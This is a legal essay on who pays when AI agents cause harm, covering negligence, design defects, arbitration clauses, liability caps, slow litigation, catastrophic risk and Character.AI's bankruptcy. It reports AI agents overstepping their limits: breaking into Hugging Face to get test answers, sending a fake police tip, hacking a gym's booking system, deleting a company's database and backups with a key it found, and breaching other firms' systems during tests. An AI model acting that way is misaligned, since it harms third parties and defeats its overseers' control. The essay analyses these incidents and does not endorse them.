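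If a human security tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, Hugging Face could have sued him for hacking. It could also have argued that OpenAI was vicariously liable because he did it as part of his job. But if an AI agent does the same thing, there is no wrongdoer for whom OpenAI can be vicariously liable.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that under current law an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being liable. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report, also mentions that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Knowingly filing a false police report is generally a crime, but nobody filed this one knowingly if no human at Anthropic knew about it.

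The gap Weil describes is smaller for victims seeking damages than for prosecutors, because negligence doesn't require intent. If the police had arrested an innocent man because of the fake tip, he could have argued that Anthropic should have stopped a model under test from contacting the outside world. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. He expects that plaintiffs will have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but thinks negligence liability can still push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security.

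Calo and Weil could both be right. If Calo's prediction is correct, the innocent man recovers damages when Anthropic was careless and gets nothing when the company took every reasonable precaution. Weil's gap would then consist of the harm that careful companies cause, along with financial losses that negligence law often doesn't cover. Nobody knows how large that gap is. It depends on how often agents cause serious harm despite good precautions, and on how strictly courts define reasonable precautions. Some bills in Congress would extend liability to part of the gap.

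A company's knowledge could shrink the gap further. In tort law, a person intends a result if she knows it is practically certain to follow, even if she doesn't want it. California alleges a record of more than 80 agents or groups of agents out of control. A plaintiff could argue that a company with that record knows its next test will end with an agent getting into somebody's computers. But courts usually require near certainty of harm to a particular person or small group. Knowing that something will go wrong eventually is normally evidence of negligence, not intent.

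### Who pays for the gym class?

Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the gym's booking system and removed another member to make room. Little else about the incident is public, so the details and figures below are invented.

The woman who lost her place has a simple claim against the gym, which took her booking and didn't honor it. The gym would probably refund her, and nobody would go to court over one class. The gym has the larger loss. Suppose it spends $10,000 finding out what happened and repairing the system, then sues everyone involved for negligence. A court might divide the blame like this:

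| Party | Possible mistake | Share of blame | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Told the agent to get him in whatever it took | 10% | $1,000 |
| Company that sold the agent | Put no limits on what it could do to other people's bookings | 40% | $4,000 |
| Developer of the model | Trained a model that treats a security barrier as an obstacle to get around | 30% | $3,000 |
| Gym | Left the booking system poorly protected | 20% | $2,000 |

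The user's share of liability depends heavily on what he told the agent. If he only asked for a place in the class, most people would expect the agent to join a waiting list or watch for a cancellation, so his share should be close to zero. It should rise if he found out what the agent had done and went to the class anyway. In agency law, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act can become responsible for it. An AI agent isn't a legal agent, but a judge might well apply the same idea. If he used the same agent to get into another full class the following week, he couldn't claim to be surprised if it did the same thing again.

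The gym's share of the blame depends on how hard its booking system was to exploit. If any member could cancel anyone else's booking by changing a number in a web address, the gym or its software supplier deserves much more of the blame. If the agent defeated good security, the gym's share might be zero.

The seller has the largest share of the liability here because it could have made the agent ask before changing anything that didn't belong to the user. The developer could reply that it gave the seller a tool for restricting the agent, which the seller never switched on. Each would then want the other's internal messages, and those messages would be useful to the gym.

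The percentages matter most when a defendant can't pay. If the seller is bankrupt and each defendant owes only its own share, the gym collects $4,000 from the user and the developer and bears the other $6,000. Under a rule called joint and several liability, the gym can collect the full $8,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. American states are divided between these rules, and many mix them. Australian law generally makes each careless defendant pay only its own share of a financial loss. Joint liability gives a developer a good reason to check whether the startups that build on its model have insurance.

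This example has one agent and one victim. If the gym had its own AI agent managing bookings, and the user's agent had persuaded it to remove the member, the gym would be a deployer as well as a victim. The gym's share of the liability might then be the largest.

### When the agent harms a paying customer

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company that was using the agent. According to Wilk Auslander, the agent was trying to fix a login problem when it found a key to the company's cloud account and used it to erase the database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS got its data back because the cloud provider had separate disaster backups that the agent hadn't reached.

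If the data had been lost permanently, PocketOS could have blamed Anthropic, the cloud provider and the seller of the coding agent. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, but a confirmation step might have prevented it. The cloud provider could also have kept the ordinary backups out of reach of the key the agent used. All three companies could have answered that PocketOS left a powerful key where its agent could find it. PocketOS's founder blamed "systemic failures", which would make it hard to hold one supplier solely responsible.

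PocketOS would have faced an obstacle that the Australian gym doesn't, because it was a paying customer and software contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover, often to the fees it paid over the previous year. If PocketOS had paid $200 a month and permanently lost data worth $500,000, such a cap would have limited its recovery to $2,400, less than half a percent of its loss. Courts usually enforce these limits between businesses, though often not when the supplier was grossly negligent. Suing for negligence or a defective product instead might not help, because courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage or as a purely financial loss.

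PocketOS would also have owed its own customers whatever it had promised them. It could have paid all their claims while recovering almost nothing from its suppliers. A stranger whose data the agent had deleted wouldn't have signed any contract, so they could have sued those suppliers for the full loss. The seller of a coding agent may therefore have a stronger financial reason to protect strangers than to protect its paying customers.

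## What must an injured person prove, and what stands in the way?

Someone who sues an AI provider has to prove either negligence or a defect in the agent's design. To prove negligence, they must show that the provider owed them a duty, was careless, and caused harm that was foreseeable. A person with a serious injury and good records may be able to prove one of these. Many people with smaller losses won't get the chance to try, because of terms they accepted when they signed up or because the case would cost more than they could win.

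### Does the company owe a stranger a duty?

An AI agent's provider usually owes a duty of care to anyone the agent physically injures. American law generally requires anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care. Since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a New York case about a car with a defective wheel, courts have let injured people sue manufacturers they never dealt with. Suppose an agent that runs a factory's machinery restarts a conveyor belt while a visiting electrician is repairing it. The electrician has no contract with the agent's provider, but he should have little trouble establishing that it owed him a duty.

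Duty is harder to establish when a human does the harm. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge school shooting suits. OpenAI argues that no law required it to tell the police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and that a chatbot developer doesn't have a therapist's duty to warn. People generally don't have to prevent somebody else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The electrician doesn't need that exception, because the provider's own software restarted the belt.

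### What counts as careless?

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that existing tort law can handle most AI harms, but she makes an exception for the ordinary test of carelessness. She points out that there is no explicit agreement about the cost of precautions, the probability of harm or its size for AI, so the Hand formula, which weighs these against each other, is hard to apply. A jury would struggle to say how many weeks of testing an agent needs before release.

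The lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse the company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held tug owners liable for cargo barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a jury could find it careless to let an agent empty an account without asking, even if most agents on the market can do the same.

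Claimants will probably do best by pointing to a missing basic control. The Ohio customer who lost $82,000 to a forged invoice can argue that the budgeting company should have limited transfers to strangers, without having to explain how machine learning works. That argument fails against a careful company, and Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

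### A safer model or a safer setting

In a design defect case, the electrician could propose a different model or a control outside the model. Proposing a different model is harder, because his expert would have to show that it would have left the belt off, that the provider could have used it at a reasonable cost, and that it would still have run the factory properly. A model that never restarted any machine would be safe, but it couldn't run the factory. The expert would also want to test the original model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

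A control outside the model is much easier to explain. Factories have long used physical locks that keep a machine off while someone works on it, and the provider could have stopped the agent from overriding those locks. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the feasibility of a less risky architecture is itself evidence of a defect, and that easily bypassed safeguards reflect an unreasonable design if sturdier ones were feasible.

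According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. If the key it found had worked only there, the live database would have been safe whichever model the agent used. This is an argument for blaming whoever issued the key, and it may weaken a claim against the developer.

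### Would the harm have happened anyway?

An agent may behave differently when it gets the same instructions twice. This makes it hard for an injured person to prove what a safer agent would have done, but not what the agent actually did, provided the logs survive.

Suppose the budgeting company's model pays 4 percent of forged invoices, and a better-trained version would have paid 1 percent. The better version would have prevented about three of every four bad payments, so there is a 75 percent chance that it would have saved the Ohio customer's money, which is enough in a civil case.

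Let r be the failure rate of the model the company used and s the rate of a safer one. The chance that the safer model would have prevented a particular failure is (r − s)/r, assuming it never fails where the original succeeded. The claimant needs this chance to exceed one half, so the safer model must cut failures by more than half. If the company's model paid 4 percent of forged invoices and the safer one would have paid 3 percent, the chance is 25 percent and the claimant loses. Every other victim's claim fails for the same reason, although the company's carelessness caused a quarter of their losses. Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals.

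This could leave out safeguards that are worth having. The shopping agent's purchase alert halved the harm at a modest cost, but no individual victim could show that it would *probably* have prevented her loss, because the chance is exactly 50 percent. A hard limit avoids this problem. If the agent couldn't send more than $500 without approval, it would be clear, without running it a thousand times, that the limit would have blocked an unapproved $82,000 transfer.

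### When the behavior surprised its maker

A company will often argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent did. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives this argument some weight, because agents can take actions that their makers didn't anticipate and that no human chose. Lior replies that a jury need only find that the harm came from a general type of risk that a reasonable company would have guarded against, not that the company foresaw the exact sequence of events. The American Law Institute's summary of the law leaves jurors to decide how broadly to define that risk, using their "judgment and common sense".

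Lior is right that requiring a precise description of the harm would let companies avoid liability for the unpredictability they chose to sell. But a description can also be too broad. She cites the thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make paperclips as a sign that catastrophic harm is foreseeable. By that standard, almost any harm would be foreseeable. "An agent under test may break into other companies' computers" is more useful because it identifies a danger that someone can take precautions against.

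*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foreseeing a class of failures may establish some duty of care, but objects that this doesn't help a court divide fault between the developer, the deployer and the user. That is true, but it affects how much each of them pays more than whether the victim recovers anything.

Each new incident makes it harder for a lab that runs a test badly to claim that nobody expected its model to escape. By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had breached other companies' systems, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Anthropic's models had breached three companies since April. Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for accidentally giving its model internet access during a test. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct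 as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that users may also become easier to hold responsible under English negligence law as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

The best evidence of foreseeability is a company's own test results. If a report showed that the agent paid 4 percent of forged invoices in tests before release, the Ohio customer could use it to prove both how likely the harm was and that the company knew. Published risk reports can help too, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a company's own statements when its opponent offers them. But a general statement that agents sometimes follow malicious instructions is weaker evidence than a test of the same failure. The company can also use such a statement to show the jury that it looked for the problem and warned people about it.

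### Does this discourage companies from testing?

Fear of legal discovery can make a company reluctant to run a test that might go badly. Publishing bad results also seems to attract lawsuits, judging by the Food and Drug Administration's hidden database of device problems.

The worry is less convincing when applied to testing itself. Negligence law also covers what a company *should* have known, so a provider can't defend itself by saying it didn't look, especially after its rivals have reported the same problem. Punitive damages are a bigger risk for a company that finds a danger and ignores it than for one that fixes it. In federal court, the claimant generally can't use a fix made after her injury to prove that the earlier version was defective or that the provider was careless.

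A company has more reason to avoid testing when it suspects a serious flaw that would be expensive to fix, because a test would create evidence of the flaw without making it any cheaper to fix. The company might ask its lawyers to commission the test, which can make the results privileged and keep them from claimants and outside researchers. Liability therefore seems more likely to make companies keep test results secret than to stop them testing altogether.

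Governments can give companies less reason to avoid a paper trail by requiring them to report failures. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents with their models, and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stanciuc reported.

### Who has the logs?

The claimant needs records that show what the agent read, what it did and who could have stopped it, but most of these records belong to other people.

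| Record | Who usually has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and approvals | User and deployer | Whether the user asked for the harmful act or waved it through |
| What the agent read, and each action it took | Deployer, sometimes the developer | What set off the mistake |
| Model version, settings and safety alerts | Developer, sometimes the deployer | Whether the design was defective and what the company knew |
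| Visits to an outside system | The system's owner | When the agent got in and what it changed |

Some of these records may disappear long before anyone sues. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), the company keeps a user's chats for five years if she lets it train on them, and for 30 days if she doesn't. In California, an injured person generally has two years to sue. A customer who picks the more private setting may lose evidence without realizing it. She can guard against this by saving her own copy and writing to ask every company involved to keep its records. A court can also order a company to stop deleting records. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased.

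Chat logs don't always help the claimant's case. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The victims' lawyers rely on other parts of the same conversations. OpenAI wanted to keep the excerpts in the complaint secret, citing privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications, but the judge made most of them public.

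Someone harmed by another person's agent may not even know whom to ask for evidence. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agents, found that Perplexity's Comet browser shows its user a record of everything the agent does, but found no documented way for a website to recognize the agent. Its visits appear to come from the user's home internet connection, so to the website's owner they look like an ordinary customer's.

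Lior suggests borrowing a rule from lawsuits over DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Many daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so some courts made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market. The rule would give AI companies a good reason to make their agents traceable. But courts have rarely used it for other products, partly because the pills were interchangeable, unlike two agents built on different models with different permissions.

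### Inferring fault without opening the model

A claimant doesn't always have to explain how the model went wrong. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Lior told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

Her argument rests on an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it, if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he didn't have to show who had dropped it. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that lawyers who expect negligence law to fail for robots have overlooked this kind of inference, which doesn't require anyone to find the faulty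 line of code.

The rule should help most when an agent does something that any competent provider would have blocked, such as sending a customer's entire balance to a stranger. It helps less with mistakes that even careful companies can't yet prevent, because those mistakes don't imply carelessness. The rule is also harder to apply when control is shared. A self-driving car with no human driver has one obvious operator, but the budgeting company, the AI lab and the customer each controlled part of what her agent did. Even so, an inference of carelessness would put pressure on the companies to produce the logs, since that is the easiest way to rebut it.

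### Arbitration and class waivers

Many customers can't take their case to a jury, however strong it is. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require American consumers to take most disputes to a private arbitrator, and state that "class arbitrations, class actions, and representative actions are prohibited". New users can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, but few are likely to do this before something goes wrong. Perplexity's *Terms of Service* (2026) also contain an arbitration clause and a class waiver, with a right to opt out. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain neither clause and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

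The Supreme Court made class waivers much easier to enforce in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). AT&T had charged a California couple $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California's courts would have let them bring a class action despite the waiver in their contract, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. The 200,000 customers whose agent overcharged them by $30 each would face the same obstacle.

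Very few people bring these small claims alone. Judith Resnik's *Diffusing Disputes* (2015) found that 134 people filed arbitration claims against AT&T between 2009 and 2014, when the company had at least 85 million wireless customers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) covered credit cards, bank accounts and several types of loan. It found that consumers filed about 25 arbitrations a year for claims of $1,000 or less, while class settlements made roughly 32 million people a year eligible for money or other relief.

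These figures suggest that a class waiver removes most of the claims a company would otherwise have to pay. They don't prove that arbitration itself deters people, since hardly anyone goes to court alone over $30 either. In the earlier shopping agent example, the complete fix paid for itself only if at least 60 percent of victims recovered their losses, which is very unlikely without class actions.

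Lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped arbitration from its customer terms in 2021 after about 75,000 demands from users of its Echo speakers. OpenAI's terms reduce the fees this tactic can generate. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers make similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch. For 10,000 claimants, that means 200 sets of fees instead of 10,000.

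The clauses don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them, such as attorneys general or a company whose system an agent has breached. OpenAI's terms also let users take individual claims to a small claims court. A company that isn't a party to the contract may be unable to rely on it. Microsoft, for example, failed to force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Some lawyers file class actions despite the clauses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* describes a privacy suit filed against OpenAI in May 2026 on behalf of users the plaintiff estimates number in the millions.

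### Liability caps

Even if customers get past the arbitration clause, the contract may limit what they can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is $100 or six months' fees. Loyal Agents, a research project that compared four providers' consumer terms in April 2026, lists Google's cap as $200 or 12 months' fees and xAI's as $100 or the fees paid. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap is $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic.

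The contracts also make users responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply this rule to dots, its personal agents, and require users to set limits, review the agents' actions and monitor their own accounts. Anthropic's terms go further and require users to cover the company's losses from claims that arise out of their use of Claude. If a user's agent damaged a stranger's system and the stranger sued Anthropic, the company could try to recover its losses from the user.

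Courts don't enforce all liability caps and disclaimers. Each company's cap applies only as far as the law allows, and California doesn't let a company escape liability by contract for fraud or deliberate harm. Under the American Law Institute's product rules, a seller's disclaimer can't block an otherwise valid claim for physical injury. The caps matter most to people who have lost money or data.

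### When the only loss is money

Under the economic loss rule, negligence law often gives no remedy for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of households out of a Los Angeles neighborhood for months. Local businesses lost their customers but suffered no injury or property damage, and the state's supreme court rejected their negligence claims. One accident can cause financial harm to an almost unlimited number of people, and the court saw no sensible way to decide which of them should be compensated.

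The rule is the Ohio customer's main obstacle to suing the AI lab, with which she has no contract. Fraud and consumer protection claims can avoid the rule, but she would need to show that somebody misled her or treated her unfairly.

A company whose system an agent has breached is in a similar position. Federal hacking law covers the cost of investigating an intrusion only if the intrusion was intentional, and negligence law may not cover that cost. The negligence claim would be stronger if the intrusion had damaged equipment.

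### Cases that cost too much to bring

Suppose the Ohio customer finds a way around both the cap and the economic loss rule. Her lawyer takes a third of whatever she wins, a common arrangement in the United States. She also needs an expert who can test the model and explain the results to a jury. If the expert charges $500 an hour for 100 hours, a complete victory would look like this:

- Damages: $82,000
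- Lawyer's share: $27,333
- Expert: $50,000
- Left for the customer: $4,667

Most lawyers would turn down a case over a small loss if it needed a $50,000 expert, since they often pay the expert up front and lose the money if the client loses. The same fee is a minor expense in a $5 million injury case or a class action for 10,000 people. Deaths and serious injuries will therefore make up a disproportionate share of court cases, even if agents cause far more total harm through small losses.

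Small claims court is a better option for a $200 purchase because it costs little and customers don't need a lawyer. But each customer has to take the time to go, and a company can refund the few who do without changing its agent.

The table below gives the obstacle most likely to defeat each kind of claim.

| Harm | Main obstacle | What would help the claimant most |
|---|---|---|
| An agent injures someone | Proving that a safer design would have prevented it | A missing control that would almost certainly have stopped the agent |
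| An agent deletes a customer's data | The cap in the provider's contract | Proof of gross negligence |
| An agent makes an unwanted purchase | A loss too small to justify a lawyer, combined with a class waiver | A small claims court, or an attorney general's suit |
| An agent breaches a stranger's system | The economic loss rule | Physical damage, or proof that somebody intended the intrusion |

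## Can lawsuits keep up with AI agents, and can companies pay for the worst harms?

A lawsuit over an AI agent may well take longer than the model that caused the harm stays in use. This delay weakens a company's incentive to be careful, but the size of the worst possible accidents weakens it far more, because a court can't collect more than the company owns.

### Years in court, months between models

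In each of these three cases, a product change followed the lawsuit. The times run from when the harm began.

| Case | Complaint | First ruling that the claim could proceed | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A.M. v. Omegle* (harm began in 2014) | About 7 years | About 8 years | About 9 years: site closed |
| *Lemmon v. Snap* (crash in May 2017) | 2 years | 4 years | 4 years: speed filter removed |
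| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (death in February 2024) | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months: end of open-ended chat for minors announced |

A.M.'s seven years aren't typical, because she was 11 when Omegle paired her with her abuser, and children often get extra time to sue. But after 15 months, even Megan Garcia, the fastest of the three, had only won permission to continue her case.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At about one model every two months, it would release 24 models in four years, which is how long it took to get from the Snapchat crash to the appeal ruling. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and no jury appears to have heard any of the lawsuits over that model yet.

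How much this matters depends on what a court decides. A verdict that GPT-4o flattered its users too much would be a poor guide to a model that OpenAI trained differently. But if a court found that an agent should ask before paying a stranger, the finding would apply to every later model, because the confirmation step sits outside the model. Claimants' best arguments are often about missing controls of this kind, so the rulings may still apply after the models have been replaced.

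Delay also makes damages cheaper. If a company could earn 10 percent a year on its money, $1 million payable in five years would cost it about $620,000 today. In the earlier shopping agent example, a company that had to compensate every victim chose the $1.2 million complete fix over the $300,000 purchase alert, because the alert would have left it with $1 million of harm to pay for. If it paid the victims five years later without interest, the alert and the damages together would cost about $920,000 in today's money, so it would choose the alert. Courts sometimes add interest, which offsets this effect. A judgment due in five years hardly deters a startup that expects to run out of money in two.

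### What works faster than a trial

A court can grant a preliminary injunction within weeks. In federal court, the claimant must show that she will probably win and that, without the order, she will probably suffer harm in the meantime that money can't repair. She must also show that the order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. The Ohio customer who lost $82,000 wouldn't get an injunction, because money can repair her loss. A stalking victim has a much better case, and the woman who sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend got an order about his account in about a week.

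Orders that affect more people are harder to get and to keep. Amazon won its ban on Perplexity's shopping assistant about four months after suing and lost it on appeal five months later. Florida's request to restrict ChatGPT had been pending for more than two months by early December 2026. Judges have good reason to hesitate, because they must decide before discovery has produced much evidence.

Companies can also change a product as soon as somebody sues. Within a week of the Raines' complaint, OpenAI promised parental controls. But the company picks the remedy, and nobody has to check that it works. Kentucky's attorney general (2026) alleges that Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chat applied only to users who said they were under 18, and that children could still get around the company's age checks.

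Insurers may be able to put pressure on many companies at once faster than anyone else. Business liability policies usually run for a year, so an insurer could require a spending limit at the next renewal without waiting for anyone to win a case. This works only if insurers want to cover AI agents, and many are looking for ways to avoid it.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk each year that its agents will cause a $1 trillion disaster, such as a long power failure across several countries. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth taking.

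But the company can't lose more than $50 billion. Its expected liability is 0.1 percent of that, or $50 million a year, so it saves $150 million by skipping the precaution. The precaution would be worth buying only for a company worth at least $200 billion. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award. The managers in this example may have had no bad motives and estimated the risk perfectly.

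The example may even overstate what the law contributes. A disaster on that scale could destroy the company's business even if nobody sued. In that case, the company would lose its $50 billion anyway, and liability would add nothing to that loss.

The largest companies could pay the damages from smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether an AI company could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Meta made a profit of $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it could pay $20 billion from about four months' profit. A startup that builds agents on a bigger company's model might be unable to pay even $20 million.

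### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks through smaller accidents that they can afford. He claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals the same danger, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company imposed on everyone else. Unlike the multiplier for missing victims, which makes up for people who don't sue, these damages would make up for a judgment that nobody could collect.

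Suppose an agent escapes from a test at the $50 billion company, spreads through a power company's computers and does $5 million of damage before staff stop it. The company already expects to bear $50 million of the $1 billion in expected harm each year, so punitive damages have to make up the other $950 million. If a near miss like this has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the punitive damages for each one must be $9.5 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, they must be $95 billion, which is more than the company has.

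| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Most the company can pay | Its expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.5 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $95 billion | $50 billion | $550 million |
| 0.1% | $950 billion | $50 billion | $100 million |

These figures leave out the $5 million of ordinary damages and assume that the near miss and the disaster don't happen together. The proposal can work even when the company can't pay in full. At 1 percent, the risk of losing everything over a near miss still costs the company an expected $500 million a year, so it would buy a $200 million precaution that prevented both kinds of accident. It would skip a $700 million one, even though that would also be worth taking. At 0.1 percent, it would skip the $200 million precaution as well.

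The proposal therefore works only if the dangers that could cause a catastrophe also cause smaller harms often. The break-ins that several labs reported in 2026 are some evidence that they do. But it is much less clear that a model breaking into a website to pass a test reveals the same danger as a model that could black out a continent.

### Would the proposal survive in court?

Companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a lab could stop embarrassing break-ins by running its tests on a fake internet, then release a model that was just as prone to break into real systems. Weil accepts that this could be a problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent more of the small accidents would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In the fake internet example, the court would award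 little in punitive damages. This limit is sensible, but after every accident the company's lawyers could point to some cheap local fix and argue that the incident was not evidence of a larger risk.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the true yearly risk were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the award for a near miss with a 10 percent yearly chance should be $950 million, not $9.5 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten, and jurors who had just heard about an escaped agent might overestimate the danger. The best reply is that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is probably a worse estimate. A regulator deciding how much safety to require would face the same uncertainty.

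The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion on top of $5 million in actual damages would be a ratio of 1,900 to 1, and the Supreme Court presumes that the ratio should stay in single digits. The Court has sometimes considered potential harm as well. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, and the lead opinion gave weight to the much larger loss the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm had to be harm to the plaintiff. The power company could perhaps ask a court to count its own potential losses, but not those of the millions of other people who would have lost power.

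In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, Weil acknowledges that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. His proposal would also need courts to award punitive damages when nobody at the company was malicious or reckless, which they rarely do now. A state legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages.

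Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. He's right about the problem, but his remedy would require the Supreme Court to change its position.

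### What happens to claimants when Character.AI goes bankrupt?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to court filings reported by 404 Media and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company in that position has little financial reason to prevent an injury that a court won't award damages for until 2029.

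Garcia and several other families had agreed in January to settle. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, dates the dismissal of Garcia's suit to October, the month of the bankruptcy. Outsiders can't tell whether the families had received all their money by then. But they had also sued Google, which could pay.

Anyone who hadn't settled is in a much weaker position. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and claimants have to ask for a share of the money that is left. Secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy generally get paid first. Injured people then share the remainder with other ordinary creditors, such as unpaid suppliers. Suppose $30 million is left for injured people owed $100 million and other creditors owed $50 million. All of them would get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family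 with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million.

Character.ai's bankruptcy sales would also raise modest sums. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and that Disney will pay $20 million for a license and some other assets. The cash part of the platform bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8.

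Claimants probably can't sue the app's new owner over harms that occurred before the sale. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that the buyer's original $10 million contract required a court order freeing it from liability for conversations before the sale. If the final order contains the same term, the app will continue under an owner that isn't liable to the people it allegedly harmed in those conversations.

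Such orders have limits. General Motors sold its business this way in its 2009 bankruptcy. In 2016 an appeals court let people with claims over faulty ignition switches sue the new company anyway, because the old one had known about the defect and hadn't given them proper notice of the sale. A teenager whose parents have never heard of the Character.AI sale might make a similar argument, though he would have to show that the company knew or should have known about his claim.

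State attorneys general have more influence on the sale than most individual claimants do. Officials from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company now says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy but doesn't compensate anyone. If the company deletes the chats, a child who hasn't sued yet could lose the best evidence.

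When a company goes bankrupt, even a state may have to give up its claim for money. A court ordered California to drop its financial claims against the genetic testing company 23andMe after it went through bankruptcy, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

### Insurers and AI exclusions

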